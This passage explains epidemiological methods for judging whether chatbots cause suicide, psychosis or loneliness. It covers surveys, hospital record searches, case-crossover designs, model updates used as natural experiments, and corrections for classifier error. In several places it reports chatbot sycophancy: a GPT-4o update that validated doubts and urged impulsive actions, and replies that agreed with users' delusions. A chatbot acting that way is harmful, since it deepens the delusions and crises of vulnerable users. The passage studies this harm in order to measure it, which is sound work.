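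Counting every death would solve only part of the problem, because with 72,000 expected deaths, the annual number would vary by about 500 in either direction by chance alone. Nine additional cases were enough to settle the question in Scotland, but they could not be detected against that much variation.

### Narrower definitions of a case

Investigators can reduce the expected number of cases by defining a case more narrowly. Vaccine researchers do this by counting only cases within a risk window, such as the three weeks after a single dose, which are a small part of a year. A risk window doesn't help much with a chatbot, because someone who uses it every week is always within a week of their last conversation.

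Requiring a particular kind of conversation removes far more of the background. Suppose that a case is a suicide within a week of a conversation about suicide with the chatbot. Then

> expected cases = expected suicides × share of these people who would have had such a conversation

The share refers to people who would have died even if the chatbot had no effect on them. Nobody has measured it, but the arithmetic is simple:

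| Share who had such a conversation | Expected cases a year |
|---|---|
| 0.15% | 108 |
| 1% | 720 |
| 10% | 7,200 |

The top row uses OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. People in the last week of their lives are surely much more likely than other users to raise the subject, so the row's figure of 108 is too low. Even so, it is three times the number of cases in Hudon's review. The definition reduces the background from 72,000 to somewhere between a hundred and several thousand, which is still more than the number of known cases.

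Data on non-users can't supply the missing share, since non-users have no conversations with the chatbot. Coroners could check the phones of people who died, but the share they found would include any deaths that the conversations had caused. Records from before chatbots of how many people confided in a friend or searched the web in their last week of life might give a rough substitute.

An even narrower definition would require that the chatbot encouraged the act. The expected number of cases would then be much smaller, and a complete count of a few dozen would be more informative. But the definition would leave out people harmed in other ways, such as through months of growing isolation. Investigators also need to choose the definition before they read the known cases. Otherwise they can fit it so closely to those cases that coincidence seems impossible.

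### A survey of readers' friends and relatives

Surveys can avoid some of the selection by journalists and lawyers. In 2025 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander asked readers of a blog to complete a questionnaire without telling them its subject, and 4,156 people responded. He asked whether they or anyone close to them, meaning family, co-workers and their 100 closest friends, had shown signs of AI psychosis. Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* reports that about 1.7 per cent said yes, and that they described 77 cases.

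Alexander assumed that each respondent had 50 relatives and co-workers as well as the 100 friends, which makes 623,400 people. The rate is then 77 / 623,400, or about 1 in 8,000, which Alexander rounded to 1 in 10,000 a year. To check the assumption, Alexander also asked respondents about identical twins and people named Michael. Their answers implied that 0.3 per cent of contacts were twins and 1.2 per cent were named Michael, close to the true figures of 0.4 and 1.3 per cent.

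Of the 66 descriptions that were clear enough to classify, six didn't involve psychosis. The other 60 divided as follows:

| Description | Cases |
|---|---|
| Already had a psychotic illness | 19 |
| Had other risk factors, such as drug use | 19 |
| Had no known risk factors and developed odd beliefs, but remained mostly normal | 16 |
| Had no known risk factors and became fully psychotic | 6 |

Only a tenth of the cases are in the last row, so Alexander's estimate under a strict definition is 1 in 100,000 a year. That estimate is based on six people, so from chance alone the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 280,000 to 1 in 48,000.

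The main weakness is that respondents were diagnosing other people, often from a distance, during heavy news coverage of AI psychosis. The answers about twins and Michaels show that 150 contacts is a reasonable guess, but a friend's psychotic episode is easier to miss than a friend's name because people often hide such episodes. Some respondents may also have included a striking story about someone they hardly knew. Asking about first psychotic episodes of any kind would have been a better check. The background rate predicts about 166 of these a year among 623,400 people, and comparing that with the number reported would have shown how many episodes respondents miss.

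This estimate has two smaller problems. ChatGPT had been public for more than two years, so treating all 77 cases as one year's total probably overstates the annual rate. But the 623,400 contacts include people who never used a chatbot, so dividing by all of them understates the rate per user.

Alexander intended the figures only as order-of-magnitude estimates, and they are useful for that purpose. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a chatbot's 800 million users would have 8,000 strict cases a year, compared with 213,000 first episodes expected from the background rate. The survey can't show how many of the 8,000 people would have become psychotic anyway.

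### Searches of hospital records

Hospital records contain diagnoses by professionals. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee for AI-related keywords. The search covered 215,712 patients who had received mental health care, and the researchers kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder.

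That left 73 patients. Of these, 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used a chatbot for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes. In the other 28, the researchers concluded from the notes that chatbot use had made the psychosis worse. These patients with AI psychosis are 0.013 per cent of everyone in mental health care, and 17 of them were having their first psychotic episode. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of them and set off symptoms in three who had previously been healthy.

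The study's main weakness is that doctors record chatbot use only when it comes up and seems important. The notes mention chatbot use by 45 of the patients with psychosis. If 5,000 of the hospital's patients had psychosis and used ChatGPT at the same rate as other Americans, more than 2,000 of them would have used it. The figure of 0.013 per cent therefore measures documented cases and probably misses many others. Bergson and colleagues also compare it with OpenAI's weekly estimates, but the two aren't directly comparable because the hospital figure covers more than three years and its denominator includes patients who never used a chatbot.

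The choice of hospital may have pushed the figure up. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that Vanderbilt clinicians searched the records after noticing more patients with AI-related delusions. Hospitals where nobody has noticed such patients are less likely to do a study.

*AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) describes a similar search in Denmark, led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard. The researchers examined more than 10 million notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, written between September 2022 and June 2025. The search terms appeared in 181 notes on 126 patients, 38 of whom may have been harmed by using chatbots. Delusions were the most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in seemingly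 helpful ways, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness, and 20 who used them for practical tasks.

Danish doctors did not routinely ask about chatbots, and Østergaard calls the known cases "the tip of the iceberg". Aarhus University's *New research* reports that notes describing potential harm became more frequent over time. But chatbot use was growing and doctors were hearing more about the problem, so the increase doesn't show that the risk per user rose.

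The 11 Danish patients with delusions are 0.02 per cent of all patients in that study, close to Vanderbilt's 0.013 per cent. The similarity offers limited reassurance, because both figures depend on how often doctors recorded the subject, and the two teams defined cases differently.

Neither study can rank products. The Danish researchers searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and misspellings of both, so they would have missed a note that mentioned only Replika or Gemini. If ChatGPT had harmed 30 patients and other products 20, and doctors used the word "chatbot" in a quarter of the notes about other products, the search would find all 30 ChatGPT cases and five of the others. ChatGPT's share would appear to be 86 per cent instead of 60.

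The Vanderbilt search included broader terms such as "AI", but a note that mentions ChatGPT still doesn't always identify the product, because some doctors and patients use the name for any chatbot. Bergson and colleagues list ChatGPT as the documented product for 15 of the 28 patients. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, an earlier version of the study, lists it as the "matching keyword" for the same percentage.

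Doctors' impressions differ as well. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), the psychiatrist John Torous says that emergency departments and clinics look very different from the press coverage, and that the wave of patients he had expected never came. His experience and the Vanderbilt clinicians' are both compatible with Alexander's strict estimate. A hospital serving 500,000 people would see about five such patients a year among some 130 with a first psychotic episode, so one psychiatrist might see none of the five while another sees three and suspects an epidemic.

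### What national trends could detect

National statistics don't depend on anyone suspecting a chatbot. If chatbots caused many suicides or psychotic episodes, the totals should rise as use spreads. If users and non-users start with the same rate, the size of the rise is

> rise in the national rate = share of people who use chatbots × rise in the rate among users

In the United States, ChatGPT's 144 million users are about 42 per cent of the population. If the chatbot raised their suicide rate by 5 per cent, the national rate would rise by 2.1 per cent, or about 1,000 deaths a year. That rise would be larger than chance variation, which is about 1 per cent in a total of some 48,000 deaths, but it would be hard to detect because other causes move the total by more. US suicides fell by about 3 per cent in 2020 and rose by about 5 per cent in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Even a 10 per cent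 increase among users, or about 2,000 additional deaths a year, would be no larger than the change in 2021.

Longer trends also differ widely between places, so they don't solve the problem. Human Progress' *Global Suicide Rate Dropped Significantly Between 2000 and 2021* quotes WHO figures in which the suicide rate fell by 48 per cent in Europe and rose by 17 per cent in the Americas. To find a chatbot's effect, analysts would have to know how these trends would have continued without it.

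Global totals are even less sensitive. *Global, regional, and national burden of suicide, 1990–2021* estimates 746,000 suicides in 2021, with an uncertainty interval from 692,000 to 800,000. Another 54,000 deaths would fit inside that interval, even though they would raise the suicide rate of 800 million users by 75 per cent. Some of the error is the same every year and would cancel out in a trend. However, WHO's *Suicide data* reports that 97 countries, with about 61 per cent of the world's suicides, lack good enough death records, so WHO estimates their rates with models. Such models may not detect a new cause of death at all. WHO's latest global estimates also end in 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release.

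Trends in psychosis have similar limits. If all the cases in Alexander's strict estimate were additional, they would raise the rate of first episodes from 26.6 to 27.6 per 100,000, or by about 4 per cent. A country of 6 million people has roughly 1,600 first episodes a year, and chance moves that number by 5 per cent. Existing trends can also be nearly as large as the 4 per cent rise. In *Disparities in the incidence and prevalence of psychotic disorders*, the rate among South Korean men without disabilities fell by 2.8 per cent a year between 2008 and 2017.

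National trends are more useful for ruling out very large effects. If chatbots doubled the suicide rate of 42 per cent of Americans, the national rate would rise by 42 per cent, which would be obvious. A severe risk to a small group is much easier to overlook. If chatbots doubled the suicide rate among the heaviest users, a group making up 1 per cent of the population, the national rate would rise by only 1 per cent.

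Studying a group that uses chatbots especially heavily, such as teenagers, would make the effect larger relative to the background, but it would also leave fewer cases and more chance variation. Since death certificates don't record which chatbot a person used, even a clear rise would not identify the product responsible.

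## Separating the product's effect from the kind of people who use it

Confounding occurs when harm differs between products because their users differ. One source is selection into products, as when a companion app attracts people who are already lonelier or more often ill.

Another problem is reverse causation, in which the harm or its early stages lead to the use. A man who is becoming manic may sleep three hours a night and spend the rest of the night writing to ChatGPT. In that case, his heavy use came before his hospital admission but did not cause his illness.

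Selection seems to affect how much people use chatbots more than whether they use them. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, gave 952 Americans aged 18 to 25 a screening questionnaire for early signs of psychosis. People who had never used generative AI scored about the same as people who had. But among users, 22 per cent of those at elevated risk used it several times a day, compared with 10 per cent of the others (odds ratio 2.56).

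In the survey, 47 per cent of heavy users were at elevated risk, compared with 26 per cent of lighter users. If people at elevated risk had psychotic episodes at ten times the rate of other people, heavy users would have about 1.6 times the lighter users' rate even if chatbots had no effect. But the survey covered a single point in time, so it can't rule out that heavy use caused some of the symptoms.

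Repeated surveys can help show whether chatbot use comes before loneliness or after it. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later felt lonelier. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn describe these analyses as exploratory. Both directions are plausible, and the result depended on the measure.

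### Comparing people of the same age

Standardisation removes a known difference between users by applying each product's rates to the same mix of people. Suppose that adults have 1 case per million users on both products and teenagers have 10. Product A has 5 per cent teenagers and product B has 50 per cent:

| | Users | Cases | Cases per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, adults | 95 million | 95 | 1 |
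| A, teenagers | 5 million | 50 | 10 |
| A, everyone | 100 million | 145 | 1.45 |
| B, adults | 5 million | 5 | 1 |
| B, teenagers | 5 million | 50 | 10 |
| B, everyone | 10 million | 55 | 5.5 |

B's overall rate is 3.8 times A's, although an adult or a teenager is equally safe on either. To standardise, investigators choose a common population, say one with 20 per cent teenagers, and calculate

> 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8

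for both products, so the ratio falls from 3.8 to 1.

When the products themselves differ, the standardised ratio depends on the age mix of the common population. If B's rate among teenagers were 15 instead of 10, its standardised rate would be 1.17 times A's in a population with 5 per cent teenagers, 1.36 times with 20 per cent and 1.45 times with 50 per cent. Investigators should therefore also publish the rates for each age group.

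Standardising by age requires the ages of both the users and the cases, and companies rarely publish their users' ages. Dividing the cases by age can also leave few in each group. B's adult rate is based on five cases, so it could be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.3 per million by chance alone. Standardising by age also doesn't adjust for other differences between users. If B's teenagers are lonelier than A's, loneliness may still account for part of any difference between the teenage rates. Regression models can adjust for many characteristics at once, but only those that have been recorded.

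US insurance claims from 2015 to 2019 show how much adjustment can matter. Researchers studied 273,466 people in treatment for substance use who had needed emergency or hospital care because of a drug, and counted psychosis-related admissions between 30 days and six months later. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly events occur in two groups, was 1.22 for people with hallucinogen-related admissions relative to those admitted for other substances. It fell to 0.97 after adjustment for demographics and clinical characteristics, including psychiatric history.

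Differences between patients thus seem to explain the apparent excess. Hallucinogens could still be harmful, because the comparison group had taken other drugs, some of which can also cause psychosis. And if earlier hallucinogen use had contributed to some patients' psychiatric histories, adjusting for those histories would have removed part of hallucinogens' effect.

### How adjustment can hide harm

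The same risk arises with chatbots. Suppose the table above showed the same numbers for heavy and light users instead of teenagers and adults. Both products started with 5 per cent heavy users, but B's design then turned many light users into heavy ones by sending them messages whenever they stayed away. B's design has raised its rate from 1.45 to 5.5 per million, but an investigator who standardises by heavy use will still find a ratio of 1.

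The arithmetic is identical in the two examples, so the data alone can't show which result is right. Age is a confounder because using a chatbot doesn't change a user's age, so adjusting for it removes a distortion. Heavy use can be a mediator, a step on the path from the product to the harm, and when it is, adjusting for it removes part of the product's effect.

A product can also cause harm by drawing in people who would otherwise use no chatbot. Suppose teenagers have a background rate of 4 cases per million and using any chatbot adds 6 per million. If B's cartoon characters attract 5 million teenagers who would otherwise have used no chatbot, B causes 30 additional cases. The age-adjusted ratio of B's rate to A's is still 1, because it compares B with A rather than with no chatbot use.

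Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, report data that fit either reading. They surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. More intensive use at the start predicted more intensive use at follow-up. People who used it more intensively at follow-up spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Once the model included time spent in person, the remaining association between intensity and well-being was not statistically significant.

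Zhang and colleagues treat time with others as a mediator, assuming that chatbot use displaces human company and thereby lowers well-being. An analyst who treated it as a confounder could run almost the same model and conclude that the chatbot makes little difference. Intensity of chatbot use, time with others and well-being at follow-up all came from the same survey, so we don't know which came first.

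Investigators can avoid most of this problem by adjusting only for what was true before a person started using the product, such as age, earlier diagnoses and loneliness at sign-up. This is difficult when people have already used chatbots for years.

### Four study designs

Suppose that investigators want to know whether hospital admission for psychosis is likelier in weeks of heavy chatbot use, say more than ten hours. They could use any of four designs:

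| Design | People in the study | Comparison | Data on chatbot use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort | Users, most of whom never fall ill | Admission rates in heavy weeks and other weeks | Every week, for everyone |
| Case-control | Patients, and similar people without an admission | Share of each group with a heavy week just before | The week before admission, or the same week for controls |
| Case-crossover | Patients only | Week before admission and earlier weeks of the same person | The months before admission |
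| Self-controlled case series | Patients only | Admission rates in heavy weeks and other weeks of the same person | The whole period, including after admission |

A cohort study gives actual rates and can show whether the use or the harm came first, but it must be very large to study rare harms. Suppose lighter users have first psychotic episodes at the background rate and heavy users at twice that rate. Researchers would need roughly 70 cases to detect the difference, which would mean following about 175,000 people for a year, half of them heavy users. Counting only hospital admissions would require even more people.

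At the background rate, the 439 people in the Character.AI follow-up would have about 0.1 first episodes of psychosis a year, and the 2,000 in Folk and Dunn's study about 0.5. Cohorts of this size can measure loneliness and well-being but are too small to measure psychosis. Zhang and colleagues also lost 63 per cent of their sample to dropout, and people in crisis may be the hardest to reach again.

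Randomised trials avoid confounding because chance decides who uses the chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial in which a companion chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships compared with a control condition, which is some evidence against a large average effect on loneliness. Four weeks after the study, word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. But trials of ordinary size can't show whether chatbots cause psychosis, because even 1,000 people followed for a year would be expected to have only 0.27 first psychotic episodes.

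A case-control study is much cheaper because it starts with the patients. Suppose that 30 of 100 patients had a heavy week just before admission, and that 15 of 100 people of the same age and district had one in the same week. The odds ratio is

> (30 / 70) / (15 / 85) = 2.4

Investigators should take usage data for both patients and healthy people from the apps' own records, because a patient's family will have tried much harder to remember chatbot use than a healthy person's family. Even perfect records would not rule out the possibility that the patients were psychosis-prone people who had always used chatbots heavily.

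The two self-controlled designs deal with that by comparing each patient with themselves at other times. Genes, childhood and long-standing loneliness don't change between the periods, so they cancel out. *Core Concepts* (Bots, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes how drug researchers use these designs. One study it cites tested whether the antibiotic clarithromycin triggers heart attacks by comparing the 14 days before each patient's heart attack with up to 100 earlier periods of the same length.

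The simplest case-crossover study compares each patient's week before admission with one earlier week. Suppose that among 200 patients, 40 used the chatbot heavily only in the week before admission and 20 only in the earlier week. The odds ratio is 40 / 20 = 2. The other 140 used it heavily in both weeks or in neither, so they don't affect the result.

Growth in chatbot use inflates this ratio, because people tend to use chatbots more in later weeks whether or not they fall ill. A case-time-control study measures this trend in people who did not fall ill. If 24 of them were heavy users only in the later week and 16 only in the earlier one, the trend is 24 / 16 = 1.5, and the corrected ratio is 2 / 1.5 = 1.3.

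The self-controlled case series starts from the exposure and uses all the weeks in a fixed period. Suppose that 100 patients each had ten heavy weeks in a year, and that 30 admissions fell in heavy weeks and 70 in the other 42. The rate ratio is

> (30 / 10) / (70 / 42) = 1.8

This design assumes the admission doesn't change later use. Patients may lose access to their phones in hospital, or their doctors may tell them to stop using the chatbot. Suppose heavy weeks were scattered at random through the year, but patients never used the chatbot after admission. The calculation would then give a ratio of more than 2 even if the chatbot had no effect, because the heavy weeks that would have followed the admission are missing.

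The standard case series is also unsuitable for suicide, because death ends observation. A case-crossover study that uses only data from earlier weeks avoids both problems.

### Use that rises in early illness

Comparing a person with himself removes stable differences, but an emerging illness is not stable. If early psychosis keeps people awake and makes them write more, the week before admission will be heavier than earlier weeks whatever the chatbot does. Suppose that a patient has a 20 per cent chance of a heavy week when well and a 40 per cent chance when falling ill. A case-crossover study would find an odds ratio of

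> (0.4 / 0.6) / (0.2 / 0.8) = 2.7

with no effect from the chatbot at all. The case series has the same bias, since more of the heavy weeks fall just before the admission.

Investigators can leave out the weeks when the illness may already have begun. Similarly, *Risk of thrombocytopenia and thromboembolism after covid-19 vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 positive testing* analysed the 28 days before vaccination separately. It found unusually few hospital admissions in those days, probably because sick people postponed the injection.

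For psychosis, 28 days may be far too short. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* gives a median symptom length of four months for the Human Line Project reports. If researchers leave out the four months before each admission, they can't detect whether a chatbot made an existing illness worse during that time. They could use the date of the first symptoms instead of the admission date, but Bots and colleagues consider these designs a poor choice when the onset is unclear. The designs also work best for brief exposures with quick effects, and the median length of chatbot use in the reports was 12 months.

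Reverse causation is less of a problem when comparing two products. If early illness raises the use of every chatbot equally, weeks of heavy use of A and of B will both have an inflated ratio of, say, 2.7, and dividing one by the other gives 1. If A's ratio is 4, the result is about 1.5. Drug researchers call B an active comparator. The method fails if people falling ill prefer one of the products, for example because it agrees with their delusions.

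### Model updates as natural experiments

An update changes the product for millions of people on a date unrelated to their health. If the rate of harm rises after the update and falls when the company withdraws it, differences between users are unlikely to explain the change, because most of the users are the same people before and after.

The best-known example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI began releasing on 24 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and restored the earlier version over about 24 hours from 28 April. Most users therefore had the worst version for only two or three days.

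With a complete count of cases, even such a short period could be informative. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. At the background rate, they would have about 1,500 first psychotic episodes in four days, with chance variation of about 40 either way. A 10 per cent increase would stand out if the harm appeared at once and investigators knew every onset date.

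The public reports are far too few for that. Even if all 86 known onset dates in the Human Line Project reports were spread evenly over April to September 2025, when most of them fall, any four days would include only about two, and a doubling would add about two more.

The update was also available too briefly to explain a six-month cluster well, unless it started delusions that surfaced much later. Besides growth in use, the period when the form was open could explain the cluster without any change in ChatGPT. If people typically reported harm about four months after it began, a form open from early August to early February would mostly collect reports of harm that began between early April and early October. That summer's publicity probably encouraged people with recent experiences to come forward.

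The Vanderbilt record study has a similar pattern. Bergson and colleagues point out that 24 of their 28 cases (86 per cent) entered the records after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. But growth in ChatGPT's use alone explains nearly all of this pattern, because more than 80 per cent of its use during the study period also came after that release, based on the user counts in Mengesha and colleagues' estimate.

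Other changes to ChatGPT overlapped with the April update or followed soon after:

| Date | Change | Difference between groups of users |
|---|---|---|
| 10 April 2025 | Memory covers all past conversations | Paid users only |
| 24–25 April 2025 | Sycophantic GPT-4o update | None known |
| 3 June 2025 | Lighter version of the new memory | Free users, who had to accept a prompt in Europe |
| August 2025 | GPT-4o removed | Paid users got it back |
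| 3 October 2025 | Default model handles distress better | None known |
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o retired | Still available to developers |
| 5 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant becomes the default | Paid users could keep the older model for three months |

Paid ChatGPT users got the new memory and the sycophantic model within 15 days of each other, so a rise in cases among them could come from either. Free users got the same model in April but the new memory only in June. The memory dates come from OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024, updated 2025). If memory was the main cause, cases among free users should have started to rise about two months later than among paid users. The new memory came on automatically for most free users who had memory enabled, but not for those in the European Economic Area, Britain or Switzerland, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI brings longer-term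 memory feature to free ChatGPT users* (2025).

In all these cases, investigators should compare whole groups, such as everyone in Europe with everyone elsewhere. Comparing only the people who accepted the feature would reintroduce selection bias. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers in August 2025 after protests from users, some of whom had become attached to it. Whole groups should be compared here too, because the people who switched back were not typical subscribers.

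From September 2025, it also became harder to know which model a person had used. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's head of ChatGPT as saying that the system may send individual messages on sensitive topics to a different model. A conversation that began with GPT-4o could then include GPT-5 replies to the messages that matter most for studying harm, which makes the models look more alike than they are.

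The update of 3 October should have reduced harm if bad replies were causing it. OpenAI estimates that the update made undesired responses 65 to 80 per cent less common in several mental-health areas. The Human Line Project has few reports of harm that began after September, but this is weak evidence that bad replies were the cause. Many people who fell ill in November or December would not yet have reported it when data collection ended in early February.

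GPT-4o's retirement offers another before-and-after comparison. According to OpenAI (2026), only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, which would be about 800,000 people if ChatGPT had 800 million users. At the background rate they would have about 18 first psychotic episodes a month, so only a large change would be visible. Losing a model they were attached to might also have harmed some of them, which would hide any benefit of removing it.

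A staggered rollout, in which some users get an update weeks before others, would solve several of these problems. Suppose that the rate of reported cases rises from 2.0 to 3.2 per million users a month where people have the update, and from 2.0 to 2.6 where they are still waiting. Publicity affects both groups, so the estimated effect of the update is

> (3.2 / 2.0) / (2.6 / 2.0) = 1.2

This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Companies already release features in stages, but usually not in an order that makes the groups comparable. OpenAI said a 2026 memory update went first to paid users in the United States, then to free users and other countries over the following weeks. American subscribers differ from other users in income, news coverage and access to hospitals.

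Choosing the first users of an update at random would be better. If OpenAI had given an update to 5 million random users, or 1 per cent of the total, for four weeks in April 2025, about 100 people in that group would have had a first psychotic episode at the background rate. Comparing the group with another 5 million users who didn't have the update would probably have revealed an increase of about half, if there had been one, provided that researchers could link accounts to medical records.

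OpenAI tested the sycophantic model on a small number of users before releasing it. The company recorded ratings, preferences and usage patterns, and the users seemed to like the model. Randomisation could not show whether the model caused harm because nobody was measuring harm.

### Negative controls

A negative control is a comparison that should show no effect. If it shows one, something other than the product must be distorting the study. *Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs* (Trang, Bazelier and colleagues, 2026) explains why drug researchers need such checks. In one self-controlled study, penicillin appeared to cause blood clots, although it has no established link with them. Doctors prescribe it for respiratory infections, which raise the risk of clots.

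Investigators can use either a harmless exposure or an unrelated outcome for comparison. Fluoroquinolone antibiotics may cause seizures, and Trang and colleagues suggest macrolides as the harmless exposure because doctors prescribe them for the same infections, but they aren't known to cause seizures. One study of COVID-19 vaccines and inflammation of the heart muscle used swimmer's ear as the unrelated outcome because lockdowns and infections could affect both conditions.

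For chatbots, late-night video streaming might serve as the harmless exposure. If weeks of heavy streaming also precede admissions, with an odds ratio close to that for chatbot use, sleeplessness in early illness is the more likely explanation for both. The control is imperfect because streaming until dawn could itself make someone ill.

Investigators can use the outcome itself as a negative control by measuring it before the product could have caused it. For example, they could compare rates of psychotic episodes in the year before people first used a chatbot. If future heavy users already had 1.6 times the rate of future light users, a ratio of 1.6 after they started would be no evidence of harm. This check works well in a cohort study but wouldn't help a self-controlled study, which already removes stable differences between people and needs a control that changes along with the illness.

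Negative controls can also reveal publicity effects, but only if publicity affects the control outcome as well as the harm being studied. Trang and colleagues note that awareness of heart inflammation after vaccination probably led doctors to find mild cases they would otherwise have missed. A broken arm would therefore be a poor control for the effect of stories about "AI psychosis", because those stories wouldn't change how often doctors diagnose broken arms.

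### The E-value

When nobody has measured a possible confounder, investigators can calculate how strong it would have to be. The E-value is the minimum strength of association, as a risk ratio, that an unmeasured confounder would need with both the product and the harm to explain away an observed ratio. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives the formula for a ratio RR above 1:

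> E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

E is about 7 for the ratio of 3.8 in the standardisation example. In that example, teenagers are ten times as common on B as on A and have ten times the adults' rate of harm. Both figures exceed 7, so age could explain the whole difference, and it does.

*Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends also calculating the E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1, and comparing it with the strength of known confounders. In the Human Line Project data, Character.AI had 2.2 times as many reports per user as ChatGPT, with a lower confidence limit of 1.2. The E-values are 3.8 for the estimate and 1.7 for the lower limit. A confounder with a strength of 3.8 is easy to imagine for a service so popular with teenagers, and one with a strength of 1.7 is hard to rule out.

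The ratio for ChatGPT against Gemini was 12, with a lower limit of about 6, which gives E-values of 23 and 11. Few differences between the users of two general-purpose chatbots could be that large. But the E-value covers only confounding, so a difference in reporting could still explain the gap.

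## Estimating rates from conversation logs

A company that runs a chatbot can avoid much of the reporting problem by studying a random sample of its own conversation logs. The sample includes conversations that no user, relative or journalist complained about, and its size is the denominator. Complaints are a poor substitute for sampling, even inside a company. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that when users rated conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, they were more likely than usual to give a thumbs up if Claude had risked distorting their view of reality.

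The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Define the event and the unit, for example a conversation in which the user shows signs of suicidal planning.
2. Draw a random sample of conversations from a fixed period.
3. Run a classifier on the sample, usually a language model with written instructions, because people can't read millions of conversations.
4. Have people check some of the conversations that the classifier flagged and some that it didn't, without telling them which are which.
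5. Use their answers to correct the classifier's count.
6. Report the corrected rate with an interval that reflects both chance in the sample and uncertainty about the classifier's errors.

Checking only the flagged conversations in step 4 can miss defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of exchanges with AI agents that handle transactions. The automated check flagged nothing, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. A review of only flagged conversations would have missed all of them, and no correction can recover them from a count of zero flags.

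### Distress, undesired responses and harm

The definition in step 1 matters most, because investigators can look for three different events in a log:

| Event | Example | Can a log show it? |
|---|---|---|
| User distress | The user believes that neighbours are spying on him | Usually |
| Undesired response | The chatbot agrees that they are | Yes, but experts disagree about what counts |
| Harm that followed | The user loses his job or goes to hospital | Only if he comes back and mentions it |

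A high rate of distress in conversation logs may only mean that people in trouble confide in the chatbot. The rate of undesired responses is a better measure of the chatbot's behaviour, but clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

Harm is the hardest event to find in the logs because it happens outside the conversation. A user may stop writing because they went to hospital, but also because they recovered or switched to another chatbot.

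### When false alarms outnumber real events

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of real events that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other conversations that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose that the event occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations, and that the classifier has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 99.9 per cent. In a million conversations, the result is

| | Real events | Other conversations | Total |
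|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 998,900 | 998,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 8 per cent of the flags are correct. A company that published the share of flagged conversations as its event rate would report 1,090 events per million conversations, about 11 times the true rate of 100.

The standard remedy is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the two ways in which a conversation can be flagged:

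> flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

> true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example this is (0.00109 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or 0.0001, which is correct. But the company has to know the specificity almost perfectly. Here the true specificity is 99.90 per cent, and the table gives the result if the company believes something slightly different:

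| Assumed specificity | Corrected events per million |
|---|---|
| 99.95% | 656 |
| 99.91% | 211 |
| 99.90% | 100 |
| 99.89% | −11 |

An error of one hundredth of a percentage point either doubles the estimate or makes it negative. Errors in sensitivity matter far less. Assuming 80 per cent instead of 90 would raise the estimate only from 100 to 113.

To measure a specificity of 99.9 per cent to within 0.01 percentage points, people would have to read about 380,000 harmless conversations. For a harm that occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations, that margin of error would still be as large as the rate itself. Real calibration sets are much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to find pairs of similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, and estimated the classifier's specificity from 94 pairs, three of which it got wrong. The correction then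 works only if the classifier flags at least 3.2 per cent of pairs, and the researchers set the estimate to zero if it flags fewer. A calibration set that small is useless for estimating the rate of such a rare harm.

Less extreme cases also leave a lot of uncertainty. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used a classifier to look for signs of problems such as mental ill health in 2,977 incident logs from British police. Human reviewers checked a sample, and the researchers used simulations to include the classifier's errors in the final intervals, which were wide, especially for the less common problems.

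*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends splitting the human checks between positive and negative examples to make the confidence interval as narrow as possible. For a rare event, nearly all the checks should go to harmless conversations, because the estimate depends heavily on the judge's specificity.

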